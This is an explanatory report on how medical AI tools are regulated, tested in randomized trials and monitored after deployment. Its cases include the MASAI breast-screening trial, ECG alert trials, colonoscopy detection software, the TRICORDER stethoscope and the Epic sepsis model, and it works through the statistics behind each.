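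A trial of 2,000 patients would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the lung clot software's benefit, so most such trials would wrongly suggest that it made no difference. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that 1,614 devices were on the FDA's list in September 2026. Running a trial of that size for each would take more than three million participants. Regulators would do better to demand large trials of the few tools that could plausibly save many lives or cause many deaths, and to accept smaller studies with process outcomes for the rest.

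The live study around the time of clearance is easier to defend. A study of five hundred patients can show that staff ignore a tool or that it rejects a fifth of their photographs, and it doesn't take years. The two sides do disagree here, because the Chamber would let some tools be cleared on the basis of a silent evaluation.

The FDA is also trying a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice. The pilot gets tools to patients quickly and produces evidence that an offline test could not. But people often seek therapy when they feel at their worst and improve with time, so without a comparison group the data could make an ineffective program look helpful.

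The FDA is considering something closer to a medical licence for generative AI. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) outlines a framework in which developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

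Hospitals that build their own models pose a separate problem because they may not sell them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

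The public documents for 259 AI devices mention a clinical study without giving its design. The FDA could address this without waiting for these disputes to end, by requiring every summary to state whether the study was live or used old records, how many patients and users it included, and which version of the software it tested. The makers already have this information, so publishing it would not delay access to useful tools.

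## What have randomized trials of AI in clinical use found?

About three-quarters of the published randomized trials of medical AI report a positive result. Most measured what clinicians found or did. Fewer counted deaths, strokes or other outcomes that patients would notice, and the results of those trials are mixed. This section starts with a large Swedish trial of breast screening because it was well run and people have still overstated its results.

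### One radiologist instead of two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could be used to select which mammograms needed two readers. The software, Transpara version 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

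Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. They published the results in stages because some questions took longer to answer.

The first analysis examined safety and workload among the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the investigators mainly needed to know that detection hadn't fallen. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false positive, meaning they came back for more tests and didn't have cancer. Radiologists using the software had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

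The second analysis covered the whole trial, in which the detection rates were 6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

The final analysis had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a screening programme that misses more cancers will usually have more of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final analysis in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

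| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why MASAI didn't prove a 12% reduction

Allegretto told radiologists in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI-supported screening "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%". Lund University's announcement gave the same figure and reported 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The 12% is calculated correctly from rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance.

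For rare events, the uncertainty in a ratio depends almost entirely on the number of events in each group. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is about

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.1515

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.88 × *e*<sup>−0.297</sup> to 0.88 × *e*<sup>0.297</sup>, or 0.65 to 1.18. This matches the published interval. The data are compatible with effects ranging from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

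MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it only had to rule out a serious worsening. The investigators had set the margin at 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The top of the range is 1.18, so the software narrowly passed. By the same calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the top of the range to about 1.21, and the software would have failed.

The 20% margin would have allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, which some people might consider too many to accept in order to save radiologists' time.

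Proving a 12% reduction would take a far larger trial. With the sample-size formula from the lung clot example, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 requires about 600,000 women in each group. England launched a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Even that trial would probably be too small to prove a 12% reduction.

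Lund University also pointed out that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. The biggest gap was in aggressive subtypes, with 43 cases against 59. Gommers and her colleagues rightly reported these counts only descriptively, because the uncertainty range for that ratio, roughly 0.49 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

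Doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other group. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers to begin with. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The European panel favours the first explanation because the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive. That is plausible, but harmless cancers can also be small and invasive. The next screening rounds would help settle the question, because if the software found cancers early, fewer should turn up later in the AI group.

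A health service short of radiologists could still reasonably adopt software that cuts their reading by 44% and finds more cancers without increasing false alarms. Many Swedish regions have already begun adopting it.

ScreenTrustMRI, a breast screening trial published in December 2026, used AI software to select women who had a clear mammogram but a high predicted risk of cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the software selects, but it doesn't show that the software selects them better than another method would, because the software had selected all the women being compared.

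### Alerts about patients at risk of dying

Some of the best trial evidence that AI advice can save lives comes from Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Software analyzed each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about one death per 140 patients.

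The details mostly fit a real effect. The reduction occurred mainly among patients whose ECGs the software had classed as high-risk, and those patients also received more intensive care. But the uncertainty range for the relative death rate was 0.70 to 0.99, so the result was barely statistically significant. In the high-risk group, 0.2% of patients with alerts died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of those without. It would be extraordinary for a warning message to prevent more than nine in ten cardiac deaths, so the true effect is probably much smaller. The investigators couldn't fully explain how the alerts worked, and several had a financial interest in the software, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

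*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes no randomized trial other than the Taiwanese mortality trial that found a reduction in deaths as its main outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a later hospital trial of software that looked for signs of a weakly pumping heart on ECGs. Deaths were 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without, and the adjusted comparison showed no difference. Doctors can confirm a weak heart with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, but they ordered no more of these in the AI group (17.1%) than in the control group (17.3%). Unlike in the Taiwanese trial, deaths were a secondary outcome, and the software looked for a different problem. Still, the result suggests that an accurate ECG reading has little effect on patients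 if doctors don't change the care they give.

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a Chinese trial that randomized 77 hospitals and enrolled 21,603 stroke patients. In 38 of the hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of each stroke and recommended treatment. Patients there had fewer new strokes, heart attacks and other serious vascular events over the next three months.

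Because the hospitals received all these functions together, the trial can't show whether the benefit came from the AI that read the scans or from the treatment advice, which a simpler program might have given. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II Data Summary from ISC24* also shows that staff knew which group they were in. This matters less when counting strokes than when recording patients' ratings of pain, but it could still affect how hard doctors looked for mild strokes.

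### Colonoscopy finds more, but mostly small growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and marks possible adenomas. Researchers have run dozens of randomized trials of such software, more than for almost any other use of medical AI.

*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) pooled 44 trials. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. In trials where each patient had two examinations in a row, the first examination missed 16.1% of adenomas with AI and 35.3% without it.

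The software made much less difference to advanced growths, which include cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that detection of these rose only from 11.5% to 12.7% of patients. For every eight additional patients found to have an adenoma, roughly one additional patient was found to have an advanced growth. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes a 2023 Spanish trial that made advanced growths its main outcome. Among 3,213 people who had tested positive in a screening programme, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% with the software and 34.6% without.

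Newer trials have also found smaller effects among skilled doctors. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested the software on 1,356 people in Taiwan, at centres where doctors already found adenomas often. The software was non-inferior. It increased detection only in the subgroup whose stool had tested positive for blood, and the extra adenomas were tiny. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* covers 914 patients seen by ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience. The examiners found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

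Doctors who already find nearly every adenoma have little to gain from the software, but this can be at most part of the explanation. In an Italian trial from 2020, the software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, even though the doctors there were already finding more adenomas than those in private practice.

Finding more tiny adenomas can also lead to unnecessary colonoscopies. In Hsu and colleagues' subgroup, many of these patients would have been due for their next colonoscopy sooner under US guidelines. An earlier colonoscopy might prevent cancer in some of them, but others would go through an unpleasant and slightly risky procedure for a growth that would never have harmed them, and take an appointment from someone who needed it more. Current guidance recommends neither for nor against routine use of the software because the evidence about its effect on cancer and death is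 so weak.

### A stethoscope that few doctors kept using

The largest trial in this section, TRICORDER, found no benefit. It tested a stethoscope with three algorithms that detect heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart valve disease (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). The investigators randomized 205 UK general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Staff at 96 of the practices received the stethoscopes and training (Hinze, *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*).

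After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in those practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with an uncertainty range of 0.86 to 1.02. The trial found no significant increase in diagnoses of the other two conditions either.

Low use probably explains much of this. Doctors performed nearly 13,000 examinations with the device, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. Even if each examination was of a different person, that is less than 2% of the 701,933 patients registered with the practices that had it. If those patients had been typical, tripling the number of diagnoses among them would have raised the practices' total by less than 4%, which this trial was too imprecise to detect. Doctors would have chosen patients with symptoms, so the possible effect was larger, but it was still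 limited because most patients were never examined with the device. Use also declined during the year, which clinicians blamed on the difficulty of fitting the device into their work.

The investigators then compared patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices. Among the examined patients, new diagnoses were 2.3 times as likely for heart failure, 3.5 times as likely for atrial fibrillation and 1.9 times as likely for valve disease. Imperial described the stethoscopes as promising in its headline.

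StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that this second comparison is not randomized evidence. The trial randomly assigned the stethoscope to practices, but doctors chose which patients to use it on. Doctors are more likely to use it on patients who are breathless or have swollen ankles, and these patients are more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. The investigators tried to match patients on such differences, but could use only what was in the records.

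The first analysis clearly shows that a health service would change very little by sending stethoscopes to a hundred practices. It remains uncertain whether the device helps when a doctor does use it, and the second analysis is a reasonable argument for another trial in which using it takes less effort.

### Few trials could have detected harm

None of these trials established that AI had harmed a particular group of patients. The nearest case is in a review of ten studies, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026). Two of its trials measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. In one of them, software found similar past cases for physiotherapists treating muscle and joint pain, and one measure of patients' function favoured usual care. A single measure in one trial is more a reason to investigate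 further than proof of harm.

The absence of other examples is only slightly reassuring, because many trials didn't evaluate safety. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools, and only 21.4% of them did so.

Harm to a subgroup is also much harder to detect than an effect on everyone. Suppose a trial is just large enough to detect a certain overall effect, and the investigators want to know whether that effect differs between men and women. If half the patients are men and half are women, the estimate for each sex has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would therefore require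 four times as many patients. A smaller group, such as people with dark skin in a trial of skin cancer software, would require even more.

### Three in four trials report success

Several reviews have counted the results of AI trials. The table includes two from 2026 and two earlier ones, by Han and colleagues and by Lam and colleagues, which Zah and colleagues summarize.

| Review | Trials | Positive | At a single site | Low risk of bias |
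|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, AI in clinical practice | 86 | 81% | 63% | Not given |
| Lam and colleagues, AI-assisted tools | 39 | 77% | 59% | 21% |
| *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* | 54 | 74% | Not given | 30% |
| Ong and colleagues, heart and circulation | 31 | 71% | 42% | 23% |

The last row comes from Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. Many trials appear in more than one review, so the numbers can't be added together. "Low risk of bias" means the reviewers found no important flaw in how the investigators assigned patients, measured outcomes or reported results. At most 30% of the trials met that standard.

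The reviews also define success differently. Han and colleagues counted a non-inferior result as positive, so MASAI would have qualified. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* classed an AI diabetes prevention programme as neutral because it did no better than human coaches, although the trial was designed to show only that it was no worse. About 32% of people in each group reached the programme's goals, which many clinics would consider a success if the software costs less than a coach.

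Most of the positive results concern process outcomes. In Han and colleagues' review, the main outcome was diagnostic performance in 54% of trials, the management of care in 21%, clinical decisions in 8%, and patients' symptoms or behaviour in only 17%. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that a much higher share, 34 of 54 trials, measured only "clinical" outcomes, but it counts diagnostic accuracy as clinical.

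In that review, chatbots and other programs that coach or advise people also had the highest success rate, at 19 out of 22 trials. Several of these trials are weak. One tested a chatbot for depression on 70 people for two weeks. Participants in such trials usually know whether they have the program and often rate their own symptoms, so simply expecting to improve can produce a better score. Of all 54 trials in the review, 12 compared the AI with a waiting list or nothing, which makes it easy to show a benefit.

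Ong and colleagues' review covers nearly 1.7 million patients, but 92% of them come from TRICORDER, where the device was never used on most patients. The review found some evidence of benefit to patients. In pooled trials of decision support based on medical images, major cardiovascular events were 26% less common with AI (uncertainty range 4% to 42%). Mobile health programs lowered systolic blood pressure by about 3 mmHg. But the researchers rated the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low, and 65% of the trials followed patients for less than a year.

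### Missing results

A success rate of three in four may also be too high because disappointing trials are less likely to be published. Reviewers usually look for this publication bias by plotting each trial's result against its size. The results of small trials vary widely by chance, so if the plot shows small trials with big benefits but none with harm or no effect, trials with those results have probably gone unpublished. The test is unreliable with fewer than about ten comparable trials, and neither Ong and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues had enough to use it.

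Maru and colleagues, in their study of completed AI research described earlier, found results for only 27 of 74 randomized trials. If 20 of those 27 were positive, in line with the reviews, the success rate across all 74 could be anywhere from 27%, if every missing trial failed, to 91%, if every one succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, and some trials go unreported for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a researcher changing jobs. But investigators and companies have more reason to publish a success, so the true rate is probably below the 74% found among trials with results.

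Registered studies give a wider view because researchers are supposed to register a trial before they know its outcome. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026, of which only 30.5% were randomized. When classified by stage, 38% of the studies were tests on existing records and 21% were silent evaluations, so in more than half the software could not affect anyone's care.

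These figures are approximate. Rokach, working alone, used language models to find and sort the studies and checked only the doubtful cases by hand. Woolley and colleagues searched the same registry up to the same month with different terms and counted about 4,900 AI studies. The largest specialty in Rokach's count is ear, nose and throat medicine, with 1,994 studies compared with 1,295 in cancer. He attributes this to software that analyses endoscopy images, but the number is surprisingly high, and some studies may have been sorted wrongly.

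The finding that the studies were small is probably more reliable, because researchers enter the number of participants in the registry themselves. The median study had 193 participants, and 35% of studies had fewer than 100. A trial that divided 193 people into two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from about 16% to 4%. Very few drugs reduce complications that much, and advice on a screen is unlikely to. That is probably one reason so many investigators choose process outcomes.

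Africa accounts for about 2% of the studies and South Asia for 1%. A tool that worked in Sweden may fail in a clinic with older scanners, or do more good there because no radiologist is available. Trials in rich countries can't show which will happen.

### Why better detection may not help patients

In some trials, staff ignored the software. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a 2021 Danish trial in which a program monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers often disregarded its alerts. They recognized 93.7% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because dispatchers already recognized most arrests on their own, following every alert would have helped only a few more callers.

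A much larger American trial, covering 288,832 clinical interactions, tested software that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records. Clinicians accepted 22.1% of its suggestions and added 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses with the software as without it. Measures of care quality did not improve significantly, perhaps because a more complete record doesn't by itself change a patient's treatment.

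Sometimes the software adds little to what clinicians already know. In a trial with 5,071 surgical patients, clinicians predicted who would die after an operation about equally well with and without a computer's risk estimate. In other cases, the software improves how clinicians work, but the trial is too small to show whether patients do better. Software that summarized the records of children with asthma cut the time doctors spent reading them from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, which is a benefit in itself. Asthma attacks did not fall significantly, but the trial included only 184 children and could have missed a worthwhile reduction.

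The review attributes the disappointing results mainly to alerts that interrupt people, and finds better results where developers built the AI into the normal workflow. One example is a trial of pneumonia software in which deaths within 30 days fell by 38%. The explanation is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The reviewers judged the pneumonia trial to be at high risk of bias, and the ECG software in Taiwan seemed to reduce deaths even though it worked by sending warnings.

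The response to an alert may matter as much as how the alert is delivered. In another Taiwanese trial from 2024, software read the ECGs of 43,234 patients for signs of a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. For patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that opens the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. Hospitals already had an effective treatment and a team ready to give it, so a faster diagnosis led directly to faster treatment, whereas there is no such obvious next step for a patient with a tiny adenoma or a suspicious risk score.

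Trials can help by testing the steps separately. Jain and colleagues describe an American trial that compared three groups of clinics to test software that searched medical records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase new diagnoses (10.3%, compared with 12.4% under usual care). When clinics combined it with a questionnaire about patients' symptoms, diagnoses rose to 15.4%. With only two groups, the investigators would have either missed the benefit of the combination or attributed it to the software. They would need a fourth group that used the questionnaire alone to find out how much the software contributed.

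## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and monitored?

The MASAI trial took almost five years from its first mammogram to its final results. A software company can replace a product several times in that period. Fosset and colleagues argue that a model may be out of date by the time a trial shows that it works. This problem also affected the Kenyan trial described in the next section.

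Even software that nobody updates can become less accurate as patients, data or medical practice change, a problem called performance drift. A hospital may start treating older patients, or experts may redefine the disease. In 2016, for example, specialists changed the definition of sepsis from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on failing organs. Fosset and colleagues warn of "catastrophic confounding" in any trial under way during such a change. That seems too strong, because the new definition would reach both groups of a randomized trial at the same time. Readers would still struggle to tell which definition of the disease the result applied to.

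### When a good alert looks like a bad one

Software that works can also change the data people later use to judge it. Suppose the hospital's sepsis alert flags 100 patients, and 60 look ill to the nurses while 40 don't. Without early treatment, half of the first group and a fifth of the second would develop sepsis, 38 people in all. The nurses get early antibiotics for most of the patients who look ill and a few of the others.

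| Patients flagged | Number | Risk of sepsis | Develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill, treated early | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Look ill, not treated early | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Look well, treated early | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Look well, not treated early | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All | 100 | 22% | 22 |

The alert has prevented 16 cases of sepsis, which makes it look less accurate. Only 22 of the 100 alerts were followed by sepsis, compared with 38 in a silent evaluation.

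Retraining the model on these records could harm patients. The new version would predict a 22% risk for similar patients. If the hospital sends alerts only above 25%, the software would stop flagging them, nurses would stop treating them early, and their sepsis rate would return to 38%. Fosset and colleagues call this a feedback loop failure.

The team could try to estimate the true risk from the 40 patients who weren't treated early. Of these, 11 developed sepsis, or 27.5%, which is still too low because most of the 40 had looked well. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by giving untreated patients extra weight to represent similar patients who were treated. The ten untreated patients who looked ill represent all 60 who did, so each counts six times. The 30 who looked well represent all 40 who did, so each counts 4/3 times. Five of the sepsis cases were in patients who had looked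 ill and six were in patients who had looked well, so the estimate is 5 × 6 + 6 × 4/3 = 38 cases in 100, which is correct.

The result is exactly right because the nurses' decisions depended only on how ill patients looked, and the team knew this for every patient. Real records often leave out such impressions. The method also fails if nurses treat everyone who looks ill, because there are then no similar untreated patients to compare them with. Withholding the alert from a few patients chosen at random would give a more reliable answer, but a hospital that believes the alert saves lives may find that hard to justify.

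### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. Epic built the model from about 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. University of Michigan researchers then checked its predictions for nearly 28,000 patients treated at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.50 of random guessing.

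The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, or 843 of 2,552 patients. Doctors gave 660 of those 843 patients antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other 183, or 7% of the 2,552, did not get antibiotics in that time. The 7% therefore measures how many patients with sepsis the model might have helped, beyond what doctors were already doing. Later papers have misquoted this figure. Fosset and colleagues, for example, write that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis cases it was meant to detect.

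Epic took a more favourable view of the same 183 patients, saying in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that its model would probably have identified them when doctors might otherwise have missed them. That is a substantial benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 patients in total, or about 38 for each of the 183. Nurses who check many flagged patients without finding a missed case may respond more slowly to later alerts.

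Fosset and colleagues also blame the poor result on drift. The Michigan researchers who tested the model gave a different reason, reported in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and didn't give the model credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A later study from the same university similarly found that the model couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

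A hospital that monitors software only for a decline won't notice if it was never accurate, so it matters which explanation is right. The first version of Epic's model also had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it is a poor example of what happens when software keeps learning.

The pandemic may have caused real drift. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* cautions that a change in the patients could have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff. The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether the model became less accurate.

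Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four large US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUROC at all four systems, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

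It still had to be checked locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. On the developer's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases detected there falls from 60% to about 42%.

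This evaluation came out more than three years after the new version did. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version. Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes Robert Califf's warning that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. Wong and colleagues' study shows that this is exaggerated, but they worked at large institutions with their own researchers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which searched the literature up to February 2026, found only 18 empirical studies of what happens to clinical AI after development, and few of those monitored a tool in live use.

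### Doctors may change as well

Monitoring the software also won't show changes in the people who use it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for detecting adenomas. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, and the study looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

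The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. An ordinary trial could miss this kind of harm or even make it look like a benefit. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software. A trial comparing those days with days without it would show an improvement of 2.9 percentage points, even though the doctors had found adenomas in a higher percentage of patients before the software was introduced than on either set of days.

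Budzyń and colleagues think this may explain part of the benefit found in earlier colonoscopy trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that it depends on whether the doctors in those trials had already been using AI, which investigators would have to check trial by trial. To measure the effect directly, they would need a comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

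The Polish study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free appointments to treat people on the waiting list. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long doctors spent looking. Either explanation would also account for the lower detection rate on days with the software, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly offset. *Augmentation or erosion* offers seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

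*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
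|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The last phase came well over a year after the first, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

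The two studies may not conflict. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed in Poland, so the doctors there may have overlooked mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure would leave out. If so, the harm to patients would be less than the headline figure suggests. There is too little evidence to tell, but hospitals have a practical reason to find out, because most plans for monitoring AI involve switching it off when something goes wrong, and staff must then be able to manage without it.

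### When a warning should lead to a new trial

Fosset and colleagues propose a system for deciding what to do when monitoring finds a problem. They focus on software that predicts risks, such as the sepsis alert. They distinguish two kinds of monitoring from research that can establish cause and effect.

Performance monitoring tracks the software's accuracy, differences between groups of patients, the number of alerts and whether staff use the tool as planned. Clinical impact monitoring tracks patients' outcomes, including deaths, complications and length of stay. The results can differ. The software may remain accurate while staff gradually stop responding to it, or it may become less accurate without harming anyone because staff have learned which alerts to ignore. Neither type of monitoring can show whether the software caused a change in outcomes, because there is no comparison group.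 Establishing the cause requires a trial or a careful substitute.

Their rules connect the type of warning to the response.

| What monitoring finds | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The software's risk estimates have shifted slightly, within limits set in advance, with no measurable effect on patients | Continues to monitor |
| Performance has fallen beyond the limit and may be affecting patients, perhaps in one vulnerable group | Pauses the software or restores an older version for that group, then tests both the corrected software and its effect on patients |
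| The software has failed badly, or the disease definition or standard treatment has changed | Stops using it until a full trial shows that patients benefit |

In one example, a team finds three months after launch that a sepsis model's risk estimates have become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The team turns off alerts for those patients and discovers that a change in hospital routine has altered when data reach the model. Engineers adjust the model, run it silently for seven days, and switch it back on.

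Monitoring can track calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a sepsis model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. AUROC, the usual accuracy score, can't detect poor calibration because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, and doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a model whose AUROC stays near 0.83 for a year while its average calibration error rises from 2 percentage points to 12. A doctor who used such a model to treat patients above a fixed risk would treat too many or too few of them.

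Fosset and colleagues' framework is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions to hospitals, including how large a change should trigger a trial. Suppose a team checks calibration every week with a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Checking several groups of patients separately would produce more false alarms. A test strict enough to avoid them will also take longer to detect real problems.

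Seven days of silent testing is also very short. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month would see about 12 in a week, perhaps six of them in patients aged 70 or over. A week is enough to check that the data are arriving, but six cases are too few to show that the new risk estimates are right. That would take several months, during which the hospital's older patients would have no alert.

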